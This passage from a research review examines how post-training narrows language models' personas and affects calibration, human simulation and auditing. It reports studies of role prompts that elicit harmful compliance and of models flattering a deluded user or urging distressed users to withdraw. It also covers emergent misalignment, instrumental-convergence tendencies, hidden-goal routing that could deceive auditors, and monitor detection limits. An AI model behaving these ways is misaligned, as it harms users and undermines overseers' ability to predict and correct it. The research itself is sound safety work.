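| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The results support this only for DPO's AUROC, since ECE improved under both methods. But neither method came close to SFT. Imitating labels teaches a model how often each kind of answer is right, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

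Xie and colleagues also built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25 to 31%, because its confidence was almost always very high or very low. After SFT, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2 to 84%.

They attribute the original model's overconfidence to reinforcement learning, which they describe as the last stage of Qwen3's training. But the smaller models in the original Qwen3 release were trained on larger models' outputs, so this one may have become overconfident by imitating them.

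Yaldiz and colleagues likewise found a much lower ECE after SFT. Averaged over three models and four datasets, it fell from 0.18 to 0.06 with SFT and to 0.13 with GRPO. But their SFT models answered without reasoning, which removes the copying step that produces near-certain final tokens. When they kept the reasoning and trained the final token towards equal probabilities after a wrong answer, the ECE was 0.09 and accuracy matched GRPO's.

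These results are compatible with the evidence that instruction tuning damages calibration. SFT data made up of labelled answers or confidence targets contains information about how often the model should be sure, while a dataset of thousands of fluent assistant replies mostly contains examples of sounding sure.

### Matching the spread of human speakers

A model calibrated to a population should answer "What do you think of the new bypass?" with the same distribution of replies that the population would give. Kang and colleagues, who wrote the speaker-mixture equation, tested how well models reproduce such distributions in conversation. They compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, on five collections of dialogue: Reddit threads, two sets of people's chats with AI systems, conversations about bookings and other services, and trip-planning conversations.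 Each model read 4,185 partial conversations and wrote the next human turn eight times for each.

They first compared a model's own entropy with its surprise at human text. Let p be the distribution of human replies and q the model's:

own entropy = −Σ q log q

surprise at human text = −Σ p log q.

If the model matches people exactly, its entropy and surprise are equal. Suppose people give three possible replies 50, 30 and 20% of the time. A model with the same shares has an entropy of 1.03 and a surprise of 1.03. A model that gives the most popular reply 96% of the time and the others 2% each has an entropy of 0.20 and a surprise of 1.98. Its surprise is high because people give those other two replies half the time. Kang and colleagues found this pattern in the post-trained models, whereas the two quantities were nearly equal in the base models.

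If a model's distribution of replies matches people's, its entropy and surprise are equal, but they can also be equal without a match. A model that gave each of the three replies a third of the time would have an entropy and a surprise of 1.10 whatever people said. It would avoid overconfidence, like a forecaster who always states the average, but its probabilities would not indicate which replies are popular.

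Their other main measure, MAUVE, compares whole collections of text. A clustering algorithm sorts embeddings of the human and model replies into groups. This gives two lists of shares, P for people and Q for the model. MAUVE then blends the lists in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculates how far each list is from the blend:

KL(P ‖ R), which is large when the model misses things people write

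KL(Q ‖ R), which is large when the model writes things people rarely do.

For each λ, the two divergences give a point with coordinates exp(−c × KL), where c is a positive constant. The score is the area under the curve through these points, and it is 1 when the lists are identical. If people divide evenly between two groups and the model stays in one, the divergences from an equal blend are 0.14 and 0.29, and the score is below 1.

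The base models had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and on both sets of chats with AI systems. The post-trained models scored substantially lower, though the gap varied between models. A score near 1 doesn't establish that the replies are realistic, because MAUVE pools replies from all the conversations and can miss a reply that belongs in a different conversation. Kang and colleagues also warn that embeddings of meaning tend to ignore a speaker's emotional and cultural state, so a base model could match the subjects people write about better than it matches their voices.

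In the trip-planning conversations, the simulated traveller has a private list of preferences, and the agent opens by asking how they are. The human traveller and a base model both said they were fine and thanked the agent, while a post-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. These counts somewhat exaggerate the gap, because post-trained models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier for the judge model to spot.

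As in most such studies, the prompts also differed. The base models continued a transcript, while the post-trained models were instructed to act as the user, so part of the gap may come from the instruction.

Kang and colleagues cite three earlier survey-simulation studies as evidence that post-trained models are much worse calibrated to human populations than base models. The first is the opinion-survey comparison by Santurkar and colleagues. In the other two, Moon and colleagues (2024) and Kang with another group of colleagues (2025) gave models long first-person life stories before the survey questions to narrow the range of possible speakers.

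Judging replies one at a time can hide how poorly a model's replies match those of a population. Kang and colleagues discuss a 2025 Turing test in which judges picked a GPT model over a real person as the human about 70% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the two were indistinguishable. Judges can pick a model that always gives the most typically human reply over real people, whose replies are sometimes odd. A fair test has to compare a set of simulated replies with a set of real ones.

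### Tandem models

Base models make realistic but unreliable human simulators. Their replies sometimes go off topic or stop fitting what the speaker wants. A tandem model pairs a base model with a post-trained one to reduce these faults. The base model writes several candidate replies, and the post-trained model picks one and must return it word for word, so it cannot rewrite the reply in its own voice. In one version, the post-trained model first plans what the speaker believes and wants. In another, it takes the first candidate that passes a checklist.

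Kang and colleagues labelled the purpose of each turn in the service conversations, such as giving information or making a request. They compared how often models and people produced each purpose and each sequence of two or three purposes. The scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

| Simulator | Single | Pairs | Triples |
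|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 0.181 | 0.277 | 0.330 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, post-trained | 0.195 | 0.299 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 0.119 | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.180 | 0.282 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.184 | 0.354 | 0.389 |
| Tandem | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.280 |

The tandem model came closest to people throughout. Its MAUVE scores were almost the same as the base models', and its replies were nearly as varied. Base models alone had a less clear advantage here than on the other measures. The advantage was small for Mistral, and the post-trained Qwen2.5 model did better than its base version on single purposes and roughly matched it on sequences.

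Selection could still narrow the range of speakers. If 20% of a base model's candidates come from a polite, articulate kind of person, a set of eight contains at least one such candidate 83% of the time. A selector that always preferred such candidates would raise their share from 20% to 83% without editing any text. The measured variety suggests this did not happen on a large scale, but anyone using the method should check which speakers the selector favours.

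### Whether narrowing causes the loss

When a model loses personas, its calibration to a population suffers directly. If commuters always favour a bypass and residents always oppose it, a model that can only write as a commuter cannot reproduce the split. But matching the split doesn't show that a model can still write as both, because a single assistant persona that chose its answer by coin toss could also match an even split. Asking several questions in one conversation would reveal the difference, because people's opinions on the bypass, parking charges and cycle lanes tend to be correlated, while separate coin tosses would not be.

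Persona range is less closely linked to calibration to correctness, since one careful forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and everyone in a varied crowd can be overconfident. A binary correctness reward can also push token probabilities towards certainty without changing the persona. But post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn, so some of their overconfidence may come from the assistant's role.

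The 200 answers from the ECE example show why the two causes are hard to separate. Suppose a cautious speaker gave the 100 answers with 60% confidence and an assertive speaker gave the 100 with 90% confidence. The ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.30 if training makes the assertive speaker write everything, but also if training keeps both speakers and raises the cautious one's confidence to 90%. A prompt that calls for the cautious speaker would distinguish the cases, since confidence would return to 60% in the first case and stay at 90% in the second.

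A full experiment would train copies of one base model on the same questions, some with a right-or-wrong reward and some with a calibration reward. Within each group, half the copies would be trained only on assistant prompts and half on prompts from many speakers, as in Oh and colleagues' persona-mixed training. At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure how often each speaker appears by default and how well calibrated each is when requested. They could then calculate what the ECE would have been if only the speakers' shares had changed and each speaker had kept its base-model confidence. The closer that figure came to the measured ECE, the more of the lost calibration would be due to narrowing. If the calibration reward restored calibration while one speaker still wrote nearly every answer, the lost calibration would be a separate, treatable effect of the same training.

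## Whether the assistant character holds and whether the others remain

When a prompt fails to bring out a cautious speaker, the model may have lost the ability to write as one, or the prompt may have been too weak. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal states, which can contain information that the answers do not show. In Olmo 3, for example, a probe found approaches to advice that did not appear in the model's answers. The same measurements can also track how firmly a model keeps to its assistant character during a conversation.

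### A map of characters

*The Assistant Axis* maps the characters that three post-trained models can play: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with the same 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 responses. They also collected responses from the default assistant, using either no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself".

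A judge model sorted the responses into those that fully played the role, those that played it while still claiming to be an AI, and those that did not play it. The researchers discarded the third group and kept the first two separate, so one role could produce two entries on the map. For each entry, they averaged the network's internal state at a middle layer over every token of every response, which gave one vector (a list of numbers). Because the model answered the same questions in every role, the differences between these vectors come mostly from the roles.

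They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Out of several hundred components, it took 4 to account for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

A few components can describe many different characters, because each character can sit at a different point along each component. The components accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variance in the models' internal states during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the subject and syntax of each reply.

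The first component was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and bohemians were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and analysts at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the full range from the analysts' end. On the other leading components it was much nearer the middle. Prophets and analysts write very differently, so this component may partly measure literary style.

The assistant axis is the default assistant's average state minus the average of all fully played roles. It points in broadly the same direction as the first component.

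### Whether the characters predate the assistant

To test whether post-training had created this map, the researchers gave Gemma's base model the text that the post-trained Gemma had written in its various roles, recorded the base model's internal states and repeated the analysis. The first three components closely matched those of the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The researchers conclude that these dimensions probably existed before post-training.

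The test shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but not that it would write them the same way, since the post-trained model wrote all the text. The test is also weak evidence that post-training preserved the base model's characters. If post-training had destroyed Gemma's ability to write as a surly teenager, the text would have contained no convincing surly teenager, and the two maps could still have matched.

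Steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal state while it writes, gives better evidence. The researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end of an axis taken from the post-trained versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often and religious purposes less often. The direction that corresponds to the assistant in a post-trained model therefore seems to correspond to helpful people in a base model, which fits the persona selection model.

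In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) took directions from a base model and used them to steer the assistant. They studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. At 17 points during the pretraining of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, they had it write about a character called Alex who had either one of these traits or its opposite. A judge removed incoherent or unsuccessful attempts. For each trait, the difference between the model's average internal states in the two sets gave a vector.

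The researchers then scaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the usual size of the finished Instruct model's internal state and added it to that state. They measured how much this raised a judge's 0-to-100 score for the trait on answers to 20 neutral questions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still steered the Instruct model. The base model wrote all the text used to derive these vectors, so this test avoids the main weakness of the Gemma comparison.

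Post-training weakened the effect of steering. SFT reduced it only for impoliteness, DPO accounted for most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy, and RLVR added little. The evil vectors had a larger effect after SFT than before it, possibly because the SFT model was easier to steer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest instead that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but this test used the same base-model vectors on every version.

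Four traits are a small sample, and a character involves much more than one trait. A drill sergeant and a bored teenager can both be impolite, and steering a model towards impoliteness doesn't show that it can still tell them apart. A trait that only steering brings out is also of little use to someone who can only write prompts. In this report's terms, the model still has the trait, but it may be outside the reachable range.

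Steering can also bring out whole identities. In *The Assistant Axis*, unsteered models given 50 roles close to the assistant, such as debugger and economist, usually accepted them but still said they were AI systems. When steered away from the assistant, Qwen described itself as a man named Alex Carter with over a decade of experience in the debugger role, and as having been born in São Paulo in the economist role. Gemma more often took on non-human identities. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, so steering a model away from the assistant is not enough to produce a convincing character.

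### Traits that resist steering

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, found that some traits are much harder to bring out than others. They extracted a vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each end of each Big Five trait, then added each vector v, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the model's internal state at one layer. The table gives a judge's scores, from 0 to 100, for four of the ten vectors.

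| Trait | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Carelessness and self-interest were both rare without steering, and steering made only carelessness common. Judge models from three companies gave nearly the same scores. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which would discourage self-interest more than carelessness.

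The vectors could also explain the difference. The researchers extract each one by prompting the model to act out the trait and comparing its internal states with those under an opposite prompt. If the model hardly acts selfish when asked, the two sets of states will be similar and the vector will be short or inaccurate. The formula adds αv without first scaling the vectors to the same length, so the same α can push the model much less toward one trait than another.

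Other results also make safety training a less convincing explanation. On a separate benchmark with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the same method scored 9.69 for the two ends of agreeableness combined, close to the 9.87 from supervised fine-tuning. Self-interest is the low end of agreeableness, so a score that high would be hard to reach if the model had resisted self-interest. Evil vectors worked on Olmo's assistant, although safety training presumably suppresses evil at least as strongly as self-interest. The resistance may therefore be specific to one model, one vector or one set of questions.

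### Which conversations move the assistant

If other characters remain, a conversation might bring one out without anyone asking for it. *The Assistant Axis* tested this with simulated conversations in which another model played the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each topic. The researchers averaged the assistant's internal state over each reply and measured where that average fell along the axis.

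All three assistants stayed in their usual range when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held whichever of three models played the user.

The assistant's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the researchers call this movement persona drift, which suggests a gradual change. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the assistant had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. It moved away when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, asked it to describe experiences or confided their distress.

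In one conversation, the user assigned Qwen a criminal role, and it complied with harmful requests. Several practical questions then brought it back to its usual range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

Leaving the assistant's usual range can be appropriate. Requests for a particular literary voice also moved the model, and a user who wants a rougher, more ironic story is asking for a different narrator. To measure the risk of leaving that range, the researchers had Qwen play a role in the first turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

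Models gave some harmful replies without being assigned a role. As one simulated user became convinced that they had awakened a conscious machine, and mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In other conversations, models encouraged distressed users to withdraw from other people.

### Holding the assistant in place

The researchers' remedy, activation capping, acts only when the internal state moves too far from the assistant. Let h be the internal state, v a vector of length 1 that points towards the assistant, and τ a threshold. The program replaces h with

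h − v × min( h·v − τ, 0 ).

The product h·v is the state's position along the axis. If it is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the state doesn't change. If it is 2 below τ, the formula adds 2v, which moves the state to τ. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in the role-play and default responses.

The researchers tested capping with prompts that assign a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same requests alone. Capping reduced the harmful rate by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That reduction would still leave about 26 to 35% of the answers harmful. The researchers chose the layers and threshold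 based on results from these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

None of the four ability tests measures role-play, so it is unknown how much capping narrows the range of personas the model can express. The capped Qwen still accepted the criminal role but suggested lawful alternatives or refused. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, the assistant expressed more doubt about the user's theories and suggested contact with other people. These replays reused the original user messages, so they don't show how a person would have responded to the better advice.

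### Steady answers to questionnaires

Researchers can also test consistency by giving a model the same personality questionnaire repeatedly. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) did this with six base models and their post-trained versions in *The Personality Illusion*. They collected 27 answers to each item by varying the system prompt and temperature and repeating each combination three times. The post-trained models' scores varied less for self-regulation and four of the Big Five traits, with no significant difference for agreeableness.

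The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper's text gives 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60 to 66% across traits. Some of the reduction may also come from base models giving erratic ratings because they aren't trained to follow questionnaire instructions. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning contributed.

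The steadier answers predicted behaviour poorly. Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. When a prompt told the models to be agreeable, their agreeableness scores rose sharply, but they did not become detectably more sycophantic.

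*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with the values and traits they expressed in their own writing. Across four pairs of base and post-trained models, the average correlation was nearly unchanged after post-training for values (0.32 to 0.34) but fell for personality traits (0.53 to 0.28). Post-training can therefore make a model describe itself more steadily without making the description more accurate.

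A character can also change partway through a training stage, and comparing only the start and end can miss this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gave Olmo 3 checkpoints 76 tasks that test for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like resources or continued operation because they help with almost any goal. The share of answers showing this tendency was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of RLVR. By the end of RLVR, it had fallen to 12% (9 of 76).

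At each of the eight intermediate RLVR checkpoints, between 26 and 35 answers showed the tendency. That variation could be mostly chance, but the fall from 28 at step 350 to 9 in the final model is too large for that. Testing only the SFT and final models would have shown a simple decline. These tasks measure one tendency rather than a whole character, but the results are direct evidence that an assistant's answers can change substantially during reinforcement learning.

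### Training a character to hold

Developers can also train a model to have a particular character. Companies call this character training but have not published their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released an open version in *Open Character Training* and used it to give three small assistants 11 characters each, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones.

Training for each character began with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease" for the humorous one. A larger model answered prompts while playing the character, the assistant answered the same prompts normally, and DPO trained the assistant to prefer the larger model's answers. The resulting model then wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and held 2,000 conversations in which it played both speakers. SFT on this material completed the training, which used no reinforcement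 learning.

To test how well each character held, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their true selves. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer. Models given a character by a system prompt often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant, while the trained characters held best on average. In a harder test, the original assistant wrote the first reply and the character-trained model had to continue from it. On the second reply, the classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the final round of supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

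This training can also make different companies' models more alike. In another test, the researchers offered each model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had a judge identify its choice. After 25,000 choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how often each model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character.

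Maiya and colleagues measured how firmly a model keeps its new default persona, which does not show whether it can still play other characters. A model whose default is now sarcastic passes their test if it stays sarcastic when told to be genuine. If it stays sarcastic even when asked to play a kind nurse, it has a narrower range of personas. The classifier would recognise sarcasm in both cases, so a study of persona range would also need to test whether the model can play characters unlike its default.

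Reinforcement learning can make other characters steadier as well. In therapy simulations, an assistant playing a depressed patient often becomes cheerful after a few kind words. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to avoid this kind of lapse in three roles: patient, student and social chat partner. They defined three measures, all based on yes-or-no decisions by a judge model:

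- prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a character's lines that fit its description
- line-to-line consistency is the share of its lines, after the first, that contradict no earlier line
- question-and-answer consistency is the share of questions about the character that have the same answer whether the judge uses the description or the conversation so far.

The researchers trained the model with PPO, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. Compared with the original model, this score rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. PPO also did better than SFT and an offline preference method, and the score stayed high in longer conversations. People who read ten of the resulting dialogues found them more consistent too.

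The reward and the main test use the same measure, so part of the gain could come from learning what the judge accepts. A patient who repeated one symptom in every line would score perfectly. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may penalise justified changes, such as a patient's gradual improvement. Greater consistency could therefore mean less variety within the character. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen characters other than the assistant when the reward depends on them. According to *CustomerSim* (2026), most research on this use of reinforcement learning has concerned fictional and game characters.

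### When the characters themselves degrade

An assistant fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security flaws, can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente propose that the training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and stay in character, which they call persona-model collapse. The models they call "base" are finished assistants that haven't had the extra fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning is supervised, so the results show what can happen to an existing assistant's characters but don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

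Costa and Vicente call the separation measure susceptibility (S) and the consistency measure robustness (R). On average across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% and cut robustness by 75%, while training on secure code cut robustness by 60%.

Because R is the reciprocal of the average scatter in repeated answers, these percentages understate the difference between the two kinds of training. A 75% fall in R means the scatter has quadrupled, while a 60% fall means it has grown to 2.5 times its original size. After training on secure code, about 70% of the repeated answers that varied did so by only one point on the scale. After training on insecure code, between 49 and 74% of them varied by two points or more, depending on the model.

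The personas became more separate but also cruder. Suppose four personas give a moral statement average ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the scale from 0 to 5, and training pushes the two lower ratings to 0 and the two higher ones to 5. The standard deviation rises from 1.12 to 2.5, so susceptibility more than doubles even though four distinct opinions have become two. GPT-4o's ratings moved to the ends of the scale in this way, and even training on secure code raised the share of ratings there from 19% to 48%.

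A personality questionnaire showed a clearer contrast between harmful and benign training. GPT-4o's susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code and by only 1% after training on secure code. The share of its ratings at the ends of the scale rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code and fell slightly after secure code. However, robustness fell in both cases, by 77% after insecure code and 57% after secure code.

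The large rise in susceptibility may depend on the training recipe. Costa and Vicente used a lower learning rate to train two Qwen models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and susceptibility rose by only 4 to 16%. It fell by 2% and 13% after training on good medical advice. Robustness fell by 38 to 47% after training on the bad advice and by 26% after training on the good advice.

General damage to a model could also make its characters less consistent, and the controls rule this out better for some models than for others. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a knowledge test after training on insecure code. GPT-4o also remained coherent, with its score falling only from 99.5 to 96 out of 100. But the coherence of Qwen3-235B's open-ended answers fell from 99 to 51 after training on insecure code and to 46 after training on secure code. GPT-4o is therefore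 better evidence than Qwen3-235B that characters can degrade while other abilities survive.

The researchers tested whether the collapse was only a change of character, in which training had simply made the assistant wicked. They had three of the original models play eight cruel or corrupt characters, including a gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard. These characters rated care and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly and mostly raised their ratings for loyalty, authority and purity. None of the eight characters showed this pattern, although a different harmful character might.

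The internal evidence comes from Qwen3-235B alone. Costa and Vicente gave it 1,000 persona descriptions and recorded its internal state at the end of each, before it had written anything. At each layer, they calculated how the variance between personas divided among independent directions. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

PR is the inverse Simpson index computed from shares of variance instead of shares of answers. If ten directions have equal variance, PR is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, PR is about 1.2. Moving every persona by the same amount in the same direction, such as towards a darker character, leaves PR unchanged.

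In most layers, the difference between the models trained on secure and insecure code was small and uneven, averaging half a percentage point. In the final layer, PR fell 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Each kind of training was run only once, so another run might give a different gap. Training could also lower PR without destroying any personas, if it moved some of them towards the dark character more than others.

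## Whether narrowing helps or harms prediction and oversight

Auditors can test only a small sample of the conversations a model will have, and they must infer how it will behave in the rest. A narrow default could make that inference easier, because a single familiar persona should behave in new situations much as it did in old ones. It could also make the inference less reliable if the model's other personas become too rare to appear in tests.

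### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues set out the theory behind the optimistic view. In their account, the characters that a base model can simulate include different versions of an "Assistant", which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs a request with a reply and works like evidence, raising the probability of characters who would have given that reply. The result is still a distribution over possible assistants, which the conversation narrows further. The assistant's traits largely determine how the system behaves, so the way to predict its behaviour is to ask what that character would do.

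For example, suppose the assistant is a careful programmer with probability 90% and a saboteur with probability 10%. The careful programmer would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 2% of the time, and the saboteur 60% of the time. After one training example in which an ordinary request is answered with insecure code, the saboteur's probability rises to 77% by Bayes' rule. If the request had explicitly asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

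Real models behave roughly like this. Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code largely disappears when the training prompts ask for such code. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying there were 38 US states. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. It then responded in German when told to be Pangolin, though its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

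Marks and colleagues also point to human-like behaviour that nobody seems to have trained the models to show. Claude models write of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with making paperclips, a common goal of dangerous machines in stories. The models' internal states also fit the theory. For example, one feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the model fails to reveal something it knows and when it reads stories about people concealing their thoughts.

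Some behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play a coherent character and doing it badly. That may be right, but a theory that can explain any strange behaviour this way is hard to refute. They also acknowledge that researchers may find features inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence from the model's internals in the theory's favour.

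### What a stable character offers an auditor

The theory's predictions are more useful when the default is narrow, though the theory doesn't require it to be. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be an honest character, who admits mistakes 90% of the time, or a flatterer, who admits them 30% of the time. If the same character answers every conversation, five admissions in a row make the honest character 243 times as likely as the flatterer, and the auditor can expect honest behaviour in untested situations. If the model picks one of the two at random for each conversation, the five admissions don't help predict which character will answer next, and the chance of another admission is still 60%.

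This inference assumes that traits carry over between situations. Han and colleagues found that questionnaire scores poorly predict an assistant's behaviour, which is a serious objection. The best reply is that a questionnaire records how the assistant describes itself, and auditors should infer traits from what it does. Results from harmful fine-tuning suggest that conduct in one area can be linked to conduct in others, but most of that evidence comes from assistants that training had made worse. It doesn't establish that good conduct in easy cases predicts good conduct in hard ones.

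A stable character should also leave auditors with fewer hypotheses to test. Marks and colleagues argue that if dangerous behaviour comes from characters in the training text, it should have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The network should represent an assistant's deception much as it represents deception in a novel, so developers can use ordinary text to build a detector for it. The trait should also be active while the assistant is acting on it, so a detector could catch it then. Anthropic already monitors detectors for a list of such traits in its pre-release audits.

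The objection is that this works only for listed traits that the network learned in pretraining. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of a post-trained model's features were new, which is reassuring. But new features often concern refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions, which are among the things auditors most want to understand.

These methods also depend on the network still representing characters outside its default range. A detector built from stories about liars works only if the network still represents liars in the same way. Auditors would therefore benefit from a model that expresses a narrow range of characters by default but represents a broad range internally. Training that erased the other characters could make the audit harder.

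Departures from a steady character should also be easier to detect. Suppose a monitor scores replies for hostility, with its threshold set so that 1% of normal replies trigger an alarm. If normal scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a hostile character scores 4 points higher on average, with the same spread, the monitor catches 95% of hostile replies. If both standard deviations are 3, it catches only 16%. The benefit depends on what the monitor measures, because a hostile character that keeps the assistant's polite manner would pass a monitor of tone, however uniform the assistant's tone was. Monitoring internal states may help, since persona drift along the assistant axis correlated with more harmful answers, though only moderately.

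### Agency outside the assistant

Even a complete understanding of the assistant may not be enough to predict or oversee the model. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible relationships between the network and the assistant character. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only when that serves them. In an intermediate case, a simple routing mechanism selects which character to play.

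They illustrate routing with two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Suppose training rewards a model for answering well but denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives users although neither character lies, so an auditor looking for a dishonest character would not find one.

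The experimental evidence is hard to interpret. In one test, the user in a conversation announced a coin toss that would decide the assistant's next task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, and showed the same preference across many variants. Its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

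The network might have preferences of its own, or the assistant's preferences might have leaked into text by other speakers. Leakage would itself be a form of narrowing, since the person tossing the coin is supposed to be someone other than the assistant. But post-trained models usually continue non-conversational text much as base models do, which is evidence against a network that is constantly pursuing a hidden goal.

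Marks and colleagues leave the question open. They expect that much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could teach a network goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character, but they did not find that the theory became less useful as post-training grew during 2025. There is less evidence on this premise than on any other in the case for narrowing.

### Rare characters and ordinary tests

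The simplest argument against relying on a narrow default is that tests can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in a proportion p of conversations, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 conversations, 1,000 tests miss it with probability 0.37, and an auditor needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a million conversations, it will appear about 1,000 times.

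Making a bad character rarer reduces the harm it does if the developers release the model whatever they find in testing, but it can increase the harm if they fix what they find, because a rarer character is more likely to escape testing. Suppose they run 1,000 tests, completely fix anything they see, and release the model for a million uses. If the character appears in each test or use with probability p, the expected number of affected uses is 1,000,000 × p × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

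| Rate before testing | Chance that the tests miss it | Affected uses if missed | Expected affected uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 1,000 | 368 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 |

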